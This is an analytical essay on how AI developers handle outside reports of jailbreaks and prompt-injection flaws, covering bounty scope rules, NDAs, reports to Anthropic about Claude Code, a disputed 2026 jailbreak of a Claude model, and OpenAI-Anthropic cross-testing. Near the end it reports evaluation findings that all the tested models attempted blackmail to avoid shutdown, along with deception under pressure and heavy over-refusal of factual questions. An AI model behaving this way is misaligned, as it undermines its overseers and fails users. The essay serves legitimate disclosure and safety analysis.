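| Restrictive | 103 | 96 have no channel for any kind of report, 7 refuse reports of AI flaws |

The label "restrictive" is slightly misleading, since nearly all of these companies had no way to receive any security report. Vendors whose policies are silent on AI flaws may also be more open to reports of them than they look. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had such a policy but had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

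### How a scope rule discounts a finding

A reviewer decides whether a report is in scope by comparing its subject with a list. If the list excludes jailbreaks, a complete demonstration of one is out of scope, and so is a vague claim. Better evidence doesn't change this decision, whereas people in the advice experiments usually adjusted their estimates at least part of the way towards a stranger's.

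A rule that excludes some kinds of findings from a bounty programme applies whoever reports them, but only outsiders have to go through the programme. If the company redirects the excluded reports to a well-staffed safety team, the rule only changes where outsiders send them.

The outsider may also lose legal protection. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action or close accounts over good-faith research. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the promise may not cover jailbreaks if the programme excludes them, and that testing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies. Someone who reports a jailbreak may therefore be admitting a breach to a company that has not promised to overlook it.

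Developers need some limit on the reports they accept, because a bounty team could not investigate every offensive or mistaken answer from a popular chatbot. But discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors, and only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. The researchers recommend that companies track these problems through a separate channel, though they don't ask the remaining vendors to start paying for the reports.

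### Why Google and OpenAI exclude jailbreaks

Google opened a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, having already paid outsiders more than $430,000 for AI-related findings. The programme excluded jailbreaks. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) told researchers to report unsafe content through the feedback buttons in Google's products. Those buttons record the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". Google also said it did not consider a reward programme "the right format" for such issues, in a statement included in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

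Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons, which let them mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that had produced it. They got no acknowledgement. A separate form for reporting illegal content carried a warning that Google might take no action. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that fixes need long-term work, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks once given a few examples.

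Google's argument is reasonable for common, minor failures. If thousands of users mark similar answers as unsafe, Google can use the number of complaints to decide what to fix, and no single complaint matters much. A universal jailbreak for weapons questions is rare and serious, so one report should be enough. The most important part of that report is the method. Google could collect the model version on an ordinary form.

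Google has also argued, in a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This is true in the software security sense, where the worry is that an attacker will reach someone else's account. But if a model helps a user make a weapon, that weapon could harm people outside the session.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems on 25 March 2026, and it excludes jailbreaks too. It does accept prompt injections that make an AI agent harm its own user, provided they work at least half the time. Four attempts give a reviewer a 94% chance of seeing a flaw that works half the time at least once. For a flaw that works 10% of the time, a reviewer needs 22 attempts to have a 90% chance. The extra work is modest, and software can do most of it. An attacker who tried that less reliable flaw on 1,000 users would succeed with about 100 of them.

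The post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, also criticises the threshold as far too high. However, it quotes more detailed rules under which OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if the result is serious and the researcher can show that it was not a fluke. At the time of the post, OpenAI had paid six rewards through the programme, and the recent average was $250, the minimum. The post suggests that the rewards may be few and small because OpenAI's products are robust. OpenAI does not publish what it rejects, so outsiders cannot tell what share of submissions earned a reward.

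### The report that xAI did not answer

In the rules of its bounty programme, SpaceXAI excludes problems with its models and asks people to email these problems to a safety address instead. Barton-Cooper followed these instructions when he sent the universal jailbreak, but he received only an automated reply, and it is possible that nobody was reading the inbox.

This is one report to one company, described by the person who sent it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are outside testers, so they would benefit if companies took outside testing more seriously. But their claim is specific, and SpaceXAI could easily rebut it by producing a reply. They do not say whether the jailbreak still worked months later. If it did, that would be better evidence of neglect than the lack of a reply.

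Developers do respond to Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, even when they dispute its severity ratings. Some of these disputes may be honest, since a tester has as much reason to rate a finding high as a developer has to rate it low. But an outside tester has no one to appeal to, because the developer that rates the finding is also the company it embarrasses.

### Confidentiality in the biology bounties

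OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks through private programmes about biological weapons. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI's programme began in April 2026 with a $25,000 reward for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions. In July, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* states that "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA".

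Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in August 2024, up to $25,000 in May 2025 and up to $35,000 by 2026. The 2025 round covered a system Anthropic had not yet released and started with researchers from the earlier programme (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants may not disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent.

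Secrecy is easy to defend before a company fixes a problem, because publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons would give it to the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Once the company has fixed the problem, it is harder to justify keeping researchers silent about its existence. The method might still work on a competitor's model, which is a reason to warn the competitor, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements do not clearly allow researchers to do so.

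These terms also remove the pressure that makes vendors act, because a participant in a biology bounty can't set a publication deadline as Project Zero can. If the developer grades the jailbreak as minor or takes a year to respond, the participant can't ask anyone else to judge whether that was reasonable. Users of the forum Hacker News complained that people who sign OpenAI's agreement have no recourse if the company rejects their submission.

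Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) deter some qualified people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one who was interested in the work but found an NDA "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign one to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when the company may not pay.

Developers can accept reports without such terms. Anthropic also takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model through HackerOne, in a programme that pays nothing. Anyone can submit without an NDA and publish after agreeing the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made this programme more open because of government pressure over the model, not because cyber jailbreaks are more dangerous than biological ones.

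### Four reports about Claude

Reports of flaws in AI products are better documented than reports of jailbreaks, because researchers often publish the dates. The table covers four reports to Anthropic, three of them from Johann Rehberger. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent.

| Report | Sent | Anthropic's first answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak in Claude Code (Rehberger) | 26 May 2025 | Rated it High, 7.1 out of 10 | Reported a fix on 6 June 2025 |
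| Theft of files through Claude (Rehberger) | 25 October 2025 | Closed it as out of scope | Reversed its decision by 30 October, fixed the weakness in a later product after January 2026 |
| Weakness in Claude Code's network limits (Guan) | About April 2026 | Marked it as a duplicate | Removed the flaw in an April release |
| Attacker's code running in Claude Code (Rehberger) | Second half of 2026 | Called it working as designed | Rehberger published his findings |

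Rehberger was the sender in three of the four cases, so his identity can't explain why Anthropic's answers differed so much. In *Claude Code*, his Embrace The Red post about the May report, he thanked the company for acting quickly. Five months later, when he already had a High-rated finding, Anthropic still closed his next report in an hour. The reviewer either did not look at his record or gave it no weight.

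Both reports were about private data leaving a user's control. Anthropic treated the leak in May as a software flaw and at first treated the one in October as a matter of model safety, which its rules excluded. Its documentation already warned users that Claude might leak data and advised them to watch it and stop it if necessary, so a reviewer could easily have concluded that the company had knowingly accepted the risk. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic reversed its decision after Rehberger went public, so nobody can tell whether it would otherwise have noticed the mistake.

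Anthropic launched Claude Cowork with the same weakness more than two months after accepting that the flaw was in scope, which is more troubling than the hour-long review. Anthropic had called Cowork a research preview and advised people not to give it access to sensitive files. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* objects that Anthropic had built the product for ordinary office workers, who would not recognise an attack. PromptArmor sells security services and gains from such publicity, but the objection is fair.

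Anthropic later listed the weakness in Cowork under the heading "Risk we missed". If that heading is accurate, the people who built Cowork may not have known about Rehberger's report. A company can accept a finding without passing it from the team that reviews reports to the team that builds the next product. The Cowork team may instead have known about the report and launched anyway, which would make "missed" inaccurate.

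Anthropic also describes three outside reports about what Claude Code did before a user had agreed to trust a folder. It fixed all three in the same way but does not give the dates. A company choosing its own examples will tend to choose ones that ended well, and researchers are more likely to blog about a dispute than a routine fix. Four cases from one company are also not enough to tell whether Anthropic treats outsiders better or worse than other developers do.

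### When the company was right to say no

SecurityWeek reports that the researcher, Guan, was displeased with Anthropic's answer, which marked the report as a duplicate. That answer is fair if somebody else reported the flaw first. The flaw had been in Claude Code since October 2025, so someone quite likely found it earlier, and the release that removed it came out at about the time Guan reported it. Outsiders can't check whether there was an earlier report, but Anthropic could settle this by giving its date.

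Companies are also right to reject jailbreaks that do no harm. OpenAI excludes those that only make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. Google (2023) applied a similar test in its first rules for AI products, which excluded harmful uses already possible with other tools. A later version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contains the same exclusion. Anthropic also considered what an attacker would newly gain when it refused Armadin's report in March 2026, on the ground that the attacker would already be running code on the victim's machine.

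That test can still go wrong, because a model that orders the steps for making a weapon and corrects the user's mistakes provides something new, even if each step is available somewhere online. But a reviewer has to read the model's output to apply the test, so a strong report has a chance to succeed, which it wouldn't have under a rule that excludes every jailbreak.

The answer "working as designed" is harder to assess. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger's attack worked in up to 80% of attempts, which would easily meet OpenAI's threshold for reliability. The attack targeted Auto Mode, in which software checks whether Claude's actions are safe instead of asking the user each time. Anthropic introduced the mode because users were approving about 93% of requests and reading them less and less carefully. It acknowledges that any defence of this kind will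 sometimes fail, so it may well have described its design correctly. But Rehberger's finding was evidence that the design is unsafe, and the company's answer does not address that.

### Bias, old rules, liability or hard problems

Rules inherited from software security explain many of the exclusions. A company that applied its old rules to AI products would accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary software flaws and reject the rest, which is roughly what Piao and colleagues found. It would also treat two leaks of private data differently if one looked like a coding error and the other like a fault in the model's behavior. For the 115 silent vendors, these inherited rules are probably the whole explanation.

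The exclusion of jailbreaks is harder to explain as a leftover from older rules at the largest developers, which have considered the question repeatedly. Piao and colleagues counted 205 changes to AI-related rules at 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025. OpenAI then chose to leave jailbreaks out of a new programme it designed specifically for AI safety.

OpenAI's stated reason is that such problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Difficulty seems to affect how fast companies act. Anthropic took 11 days to fix the leak for which Rehberger had proposed removing four entries from a list. To fix the weakness in Cowork, Anthropic had to build a new component that checks Claude's requests. An employee who found either flaw would have faced the same delay.

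The difficulty of fixing a flaw can't excuse xAI's silence, because even a flaw that takes a year to fix deserves an answer in the first week. OpenAI and Anthropic pay tens of thousands of dollars for the jailbreaks that worry them most, and Anthropic used its 2025 bounty to test new safeguards before release, so developers can't believe that jailbreaks are hopeless. It seems more likely that they think they can defend a few dangerous subjects and have given up on preventing jailbreaks in general. That would justify a narrow bounty, but not the reporting gap that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. They say that people who can't get into a bounty programme or won't sign the agreement have no good way to report even a jailbreak about chemical weapons.

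Fear of liability could explain developers' silence better than the other causes. As evidence that developers worry about lawsuits, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony supporting a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash, and Anthropic opposed the bill from the start.

A company may lobby about liability without letting it affect how staff answer email. The bounties are evidence against the liability theory, because a developer afraid of written proof that its safeguards fail would be unlikely to pay $50,000 for more of it. An NDA stops the researcher from talking to journalists but does not normally keep the records out of court, so fear of bad publicity fits the confidentiality terms better than fear of lawsuits does. Ignoring a report is also a poor legal defence if the company's automated reply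 proves that it received the report.

These cases can mostly be explained without bias against outsiders. Of the 33 bounty programmes that published what they pay for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less, so companies that accept such findings do not generally value them less than other findings. Anthropic's responses to Rehberger's reports varied with the kind of flaw, and his being an outsider can't explain that variation. Anthropic could still have discounted all his reports, including the one about a flaw it fixed in 11 days, since nobody knows how fast it would have fixed the same flaw if an employee had reported it.

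The best evidence that the sender matters comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams before their report of a jailbreak got attention. Their evidence was just as good before they made contact. A researcher without such contacts would have failed to get attention, even if staff had no prejudice against strangers and simply never saw their reports.

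## Amazon's jailbreak report on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. Three days after the release, members of the US cabinet were arguing about the finding on the phone with Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, but the government considered it a threat to national security and imposed export controls that took the model offline for more than two weeks.

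Anthropic was probably right about the flaws in Amazon's report, but the tests it has described do not cover harder flaws, where a bypass could do the most damage. There is little sign that the company dismissed the finding because an outsider had made it, but the way it reached its rating is easier to criticise.

### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are built on the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the times of day come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable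 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells US officials about the bypass |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
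| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Officials first tried to get the model withdrawn without an order. One told Axios that they had urged Anthropic for hours on 12 June, starting early in the day, to pull it. The source at Anthropic described a sudden deadline with no details of the threat. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that a bypass for one specific kind of request was less dangerous than one that removed the safeguards altogether. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, did not change their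 minds.

The order required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that this appears to be the first time the US government has forced a commercial AI product offline. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse.

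### Whether Amazon told Anthropic first

Amazon probably told Anthropic about the bypass before it told the government. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and that Jassy then raised the bypass with the White House on 11 June. They give no date or source for the notification. Three days before they published, Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, wrote that it was still unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

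Anthropic's statement on the evening of 12 June fits Herrera and Nolan's account. The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence, but that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. Someone other than the government had therefore given Anthropic the report by then, most likely Amazon. The statement doesn't prove that Anthropic had the report before Jassy's call.

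Even if it did, it had only a small fraction of the 90 days that Project Zero allows. Fable 5 had been public for two days when Jassy spoke to officials and for a little over three days when the order arrived.

Accounts also differ on why Amazon went to the government. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the bypass on a call arranged to discuss something else, and that White House officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was answering the administration's request for feedback. Both accounts may be true. Neither suggests that Amazon went to the government because Anthropic had ignored its report, as an outside researcher might after months of silence.

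### The argument over severity

In its first statement, Anthropic described the results as "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It added that other public models could find them without any bypass, and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as an example.

On 30 June Anthropic gave more evidence. It had tested weaker models on the vulnerabilities from Amazon's report that Fable 5 had found. Many of these models, including GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same ones. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models (five of its own, two from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7), and all of them produced the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

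Anthropic's case also depends on setting its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only this band of requests, which the company calls a safety margin. Anthropic classes such a bypass as minor, a bypass that unlocks one specific harmful behaviour as more serious, and a universal bypass as most serious. It classed Amazon's finding as minor and said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

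The comparison with other models is good evidence about the flaws that Amazon used. If an attacker can get the same result from a weaker model that anyone can use, getting it from Fable 5 adds almost nothing. But the comparison can't show what the bypass would do with harder flaws. Suppose a test contained ten easy flaws and every model found all ten. The bypass would appear to add nothing, even if it also let Fable 5 find difficult flaws that otherwise only Mythos 5 can find.

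Anthropic could settle this by testing the bypass on flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss. It says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes all use the flaws in Amazon's report. It also doesn't say how many attempts each model needed, which matters because a model that succeeds once in fifty tries is less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds every time.

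The government's side is harder to assess because its evidence is mostly secondhand. A White House official told Politico that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof". Slashdot's *Amazon CEO's Talks with U.S. Officials Triggered Crackdown on Anthropic Models* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that security researchers began testing Amazon's claims shortly after Jassy's conversations with officials. None of the officials quoted described the test results.

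Anthropic disputed how much attackers gained from the bypass but never denied that it worked, so proof that it worked would not have settled the argument. Officials had just seen a safeguard fail, three days after the company had assured them it was strong, and may have taken Anthropic's response as an excuse.

People on the government's side complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it "as isolated". The source called Anthropic "overly confident". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source on the same side summarised Anthropic's opening position as "this is not a real issue". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had called the risk not serious and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026,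 *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

Both descriptions could be accurate. Amodei could have declined to withdraw the model within 90 minutes while offering to work on the bypass, and an official who wanted the model offline that afternoon would have called that a refusal.

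The government's reaction is also a poor measure of how serious the bypass was, because officials had other reasons to restrict these models. Albergotti's source said the order came partly from suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. Sacks denied that the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models played any part.

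### Katie Moussouris's reading of the report

Anthropic privately gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She built Microsoft's first bug bounty, co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

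She concluded that Amazon's researchers had made the model do ordinary defensive work, which security staff need from any capable model, and had not bypassed its safeguards. She also wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defenders.

Her description of the experiment adds that the researchers used both code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, a detail missing from Anthropic's first statement. A model may recognise a public flaw from its training data, but it has to read the code to find a planted one. Amazon's test was therefore somewhat more demanding than the phrase "previously known" suggests. Planted flaws can still be easy to find, and Anthropic's later tests suggest these were.

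Moussouris is well qualified, and she staked her reputation on her account of a document that others may eventually read. But Anthropic chose her, and a company is likely to choose a reviewer it expects to be sympathetic. She had also spent years helping to negotiate exemptions for defensive security work from international export controls, so she probably opposed this kind of order before she saw the report. She may still be right about what the report contained, but a second reviewer, chosen by Amazon or the government, would have made her reading more convincing.

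About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that asked the government to lift the controls and argued that other models could do similar work. They could judge the policy and what other models can do in general, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. They therefore could not judge its evidence, and their signatures add little to her assessment of the bypass.

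Officials seem to have discounted Moussouris's opinion partly because of who she was. According to Axios, the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat", and Anthropic's choice of her as a reviewer made relations worse. Officials could reasonably have allowed for the fact that Anthropic picked her, but her politics have no bearing on whether a weaker model can find the same flaws. By contrast, Sacks described Amazon as a highly credible partner trusted by both sides, in a post that Fortune (2026) reported. There is a stronger case that the government discounted Moussouris's opinion because of its source than that Anthropic did so with Amazon's report.

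### Amazon as investor, supplier and competitor

Amazon stood to lose a great deal if Anthropic was damaged. It had invested $13 billion in the company since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Fortune (2026) reported a few days before the release that estimates put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens per cent. A 15% stake would be worth about $145 billion at Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic had also committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over the next decade, and Amazon sells access to Claude to its business customers.

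Amazon also competes with Anthropic through its own AI products and its investments in rival firms, as TweakTown's *Anthropic's own $13 billion investor helped get the White House to ban* points out. Slowing Anthropic down could help Amazon's products, but it would be expensive for a company that owned so much of Anthropic.

People usually find a claim more credible when it hurts the person who makes it. That applies here only if Jassy knew what his call might lead to, and Herrera and Nolan write that it is unclear whether he expected export controls. He may have thought he was passing on a routine warning. Amazon also had an ordinary commercial reason to test the model, because customers would use it through Amazon's cloud.

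Amazon's motives don't help much with the rating. They could have given Anthropic a reason to doubt that the bypass existed, but Anthropic accepted that it did. Knowing Amazon's motives also helps very little in judging how much damage an attacker could do with the bypass. Anthropic did not question those motives in either statement, and in the second it described working with Amazon to review the evidence.

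Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. If those companies had found the same problem independently, their calls would be further evidence that it was easy to find. They may just as well have been repeating Amazon's concern, or raising general worries about models of this kind, as Jassy did. Anthropic understood that the government had seen only one potential jailbreak.

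### The new classifier and its cost

While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

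A 99% block rate gives limited protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. However, Anthropic monitors use of the model and keeps customer data for 30 days to detect repeated attempts, and one success may give the attacker little. The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, and a variation on it might get through more often.

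Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. Even a small increase can affect many people, because attacks are rare. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is an attack using this technique, and the classifier wrongly flags an extra 1% of the others. It would then block about 100 harmless requests for each attack it stopped.

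Moussouris was therefore wrong that the behaviour could not be blocked, at least in the form Amazon reported, but right that blocking it would inconvenience defenders.

When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, so ordinary users still get an answer. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that found the same flaws and reproduced the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Blocking the bypass on Fable 5 therefore makes people meaningfully safer only if Fable 5 could have gone further than Opus 4.8 on harder flaws, which Anthropic's tests did not rule out.

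So either the fix was mainly meant to satisfy the government, or the bypass was somewhat more worrying than Anthropic's rating implied. The first seems more likely because the evidence of harm was so narrow. A cautious company might also block a technique without knowing which was true.

### Whether an employee's report would have fared better

Anthropic's rating was consistent with a position it had taken before Amazon's report. When it launched Fable 5, it said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible and that it expected people to find narrow ones. It aimed to limit jailbreaks to narrow ones and make universal ones very hard to find. An administration official complained to Axios that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. That is true, but the company had said so publicly, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the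 government had known of the planned release and had not objected.

Under that policy, the same bypass would probably have received the same rating if an employee had found it. The employee's report might have led to a quiet adjustment of the classifier, or to nothing, and no cabinet member would have heard of it. Because Amazon was an outsider with access to the White House, the government gave its finding far more weight than an internal one would have had.

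The charge of overconfidence deserves more attention than the charge of bias against outsiders. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. The company, government testers and outside firms had then spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak. This gave staff good reason for confidence, which See and colleagues linked to taking less advice. Staff also had a commercial reason to resist a recall, since Anthropic had filed paperwork to sell shares to the public. Both would also have made them less receptive to bad news from an employee.

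The timing of the fix does not show whether Anthropic would have acted without pressure, because the government intervened so early. Anthropic called the finding minor on 12 June and announced the new classifier on 30 June, after its most important product had spent 18 days under an export ban. It may well have left the technique unblocked otherwise, since it considered the behaviour harmless and the fix made the model worse for programmers. But in 2025 it took 11 days to fix a data leak that Rehberger found in Claude Code, with no official pressure, so having done nothing after three days in this case did not necessarily mean it had refused to act.

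A fix made under pressure doesn't show that the original rating was wrong. Companies sometimes give in to a demand they consider mistaken because refusing would hurt them more, and Anthropic was losing access to every Fable 5 customer.

### A correct rating and a sound process

Even if Anthropic rated Amazon's report correctly, that is weak evidence that its process would catch a more serious jailbreak. Suppose 95% of narrow jailbreaks are minor. A developer that called all of them minor without reading the reports would be right 95% of the time but would miss every serious one.

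The company did better than the hypothetical developer. It read the report, compared the results with those of at least one other model before the evening of 12 June, and showed the report to a respected outsider. It judged the bypass by what it would add to an attacker's existing abilities. This is a sensible test, and the company had applied it to Armadin's report in March.

Anthropic's process was weaker in other ways. On 12 June the public had only the company's own statement and the name of one comparison model. The list of eight models came 18 days later. Anthropic had chosen the only outside reviewer, and nobody without a stake in the result had compared the bypass on easy and hard flaws. The company might also have been able to take a precaution such as a crude, temporary block on the technique while it ran more tests, which would have annoyed programmers for only a few days. The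 two sides dispute whether Amodei offered anything like this on the calls.

The government handled the dispute no better. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models, then sent a letter without specific details of its concern. Officials presented no public measure of how much the bypass helped attackers. Anthropic complained that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. That is probably an exaggeration, because an official told Axios that the concern applied only to models at Mythos's level or above. But any developer that reaches that level would face the same problem.

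Neither side could appeal to an agreed scale, because, as Anthropic later acknowledged, there was no consensus on how to describe the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic then began drafting a scale with Amazon and other companies and opened a new reporting programme for Fable 5. The person who disputed curl's decision about a certificate flaw could ask MITRE to review it, but when Amazon's supporters in government disagreed with Anthropic about Fable 5, the only body able to overrule Anthropic was already in conflict with it. Most researchers could not have reached even that body. If they disagreed with Anthropic's rating, they could either accept it or publish the technique, which would have given attackers any benefit it offered.

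## Findings from rival developers and hired evaluators

A year before Amazon's report on Fable 5, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to look for faults in each other's models. Anthropic has also brought in outside specialists to examine its work, and some of them openly disagreed with it. Developers gave these invited findings careful public replies, which unknown researchers seldom get. Decisions that the findings changed are harder to find, often because the developer already knew about the problem or said it did.

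### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI (2025), both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The table gives OpenAI's main results, with its own models for comparison.

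| OpenAI's test | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Both perfect | o3 perfect |
| Jailbreaks (60 forbidden questions, about 20 disguises each) | Slightly weaker than o3 and o4-mini | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly weakest |
| Factual questions without web access | Refused to answer up to 70% of the time | o3 and o4-mini refused far less and made more errors |
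| Deception under pressure (13 scenarios, 100 runs each) | Sonnet 4 among the best, Opus 4 with reasoning among the weakest | o3 among the best, o4-mini among the weakest |

OpenAI treated Anthropic's models fairly. Its researchers read many of the answers marked as failures in the jailbreak tests and concluded that most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini came from mistakes by the automated grader. OpenAI also warned that it had built several of the tests to exploit weaknesses in its own models, which could make Claude look better than it was.

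Anthropic's results were harsher, though mostly about OpenAI's older or smaller models. According to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, automated agents investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Every model tested would attempt blackmail in some scenario to avoid being shut down.

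Anthropic also found that o3 behaved better than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. This result is especially convincing because Anthropic's method could have favoured Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude models did much of the scoring and that the test software may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) also reported that o3 behaved most robustly.

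### OpenAI's reply to Anthropic's findings

OpenAI did not dispute any of Anthropic's findings about its models. It wrote that the weaknesses "generally align with our own active research priorities" and pointed to GPT-5, which it had released in early August. It said GPT-5 was much less sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree with users) and less willing to help with misuse. OpenAI credited part of the improvement on misuse to one of its own training techniques, and did not credit any change in a model to Anthropic's tests.

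GPT-5 came out within weeks of the tests, so Anthropic's results could hardly have shaped it. OpenAI may well have known about the weaknesses already, but outsiders can't check this, just as they couldn't check whether Guan's report to Anthropic was a duplicate. OpenAI also risked little by accepting faults in models it had just replaced, so its response is weak evidence of how it would have reacted to the same findings a week before launching GPT-5.

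OpenAI read one part of Anthropic's results generously. Anthropic had included some unusual tests, on subjects such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, and OpenAI took them as further confirmation that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. But Anthropic had found that all the models, including OpenAI's, occasionally reported simulated wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative.

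### No second exchange

iAfrica reported that both companies planned to extend joint testing to more subjects and hoped other developers would join, and that Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted it to become a "regular practice". But shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of service, according to *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

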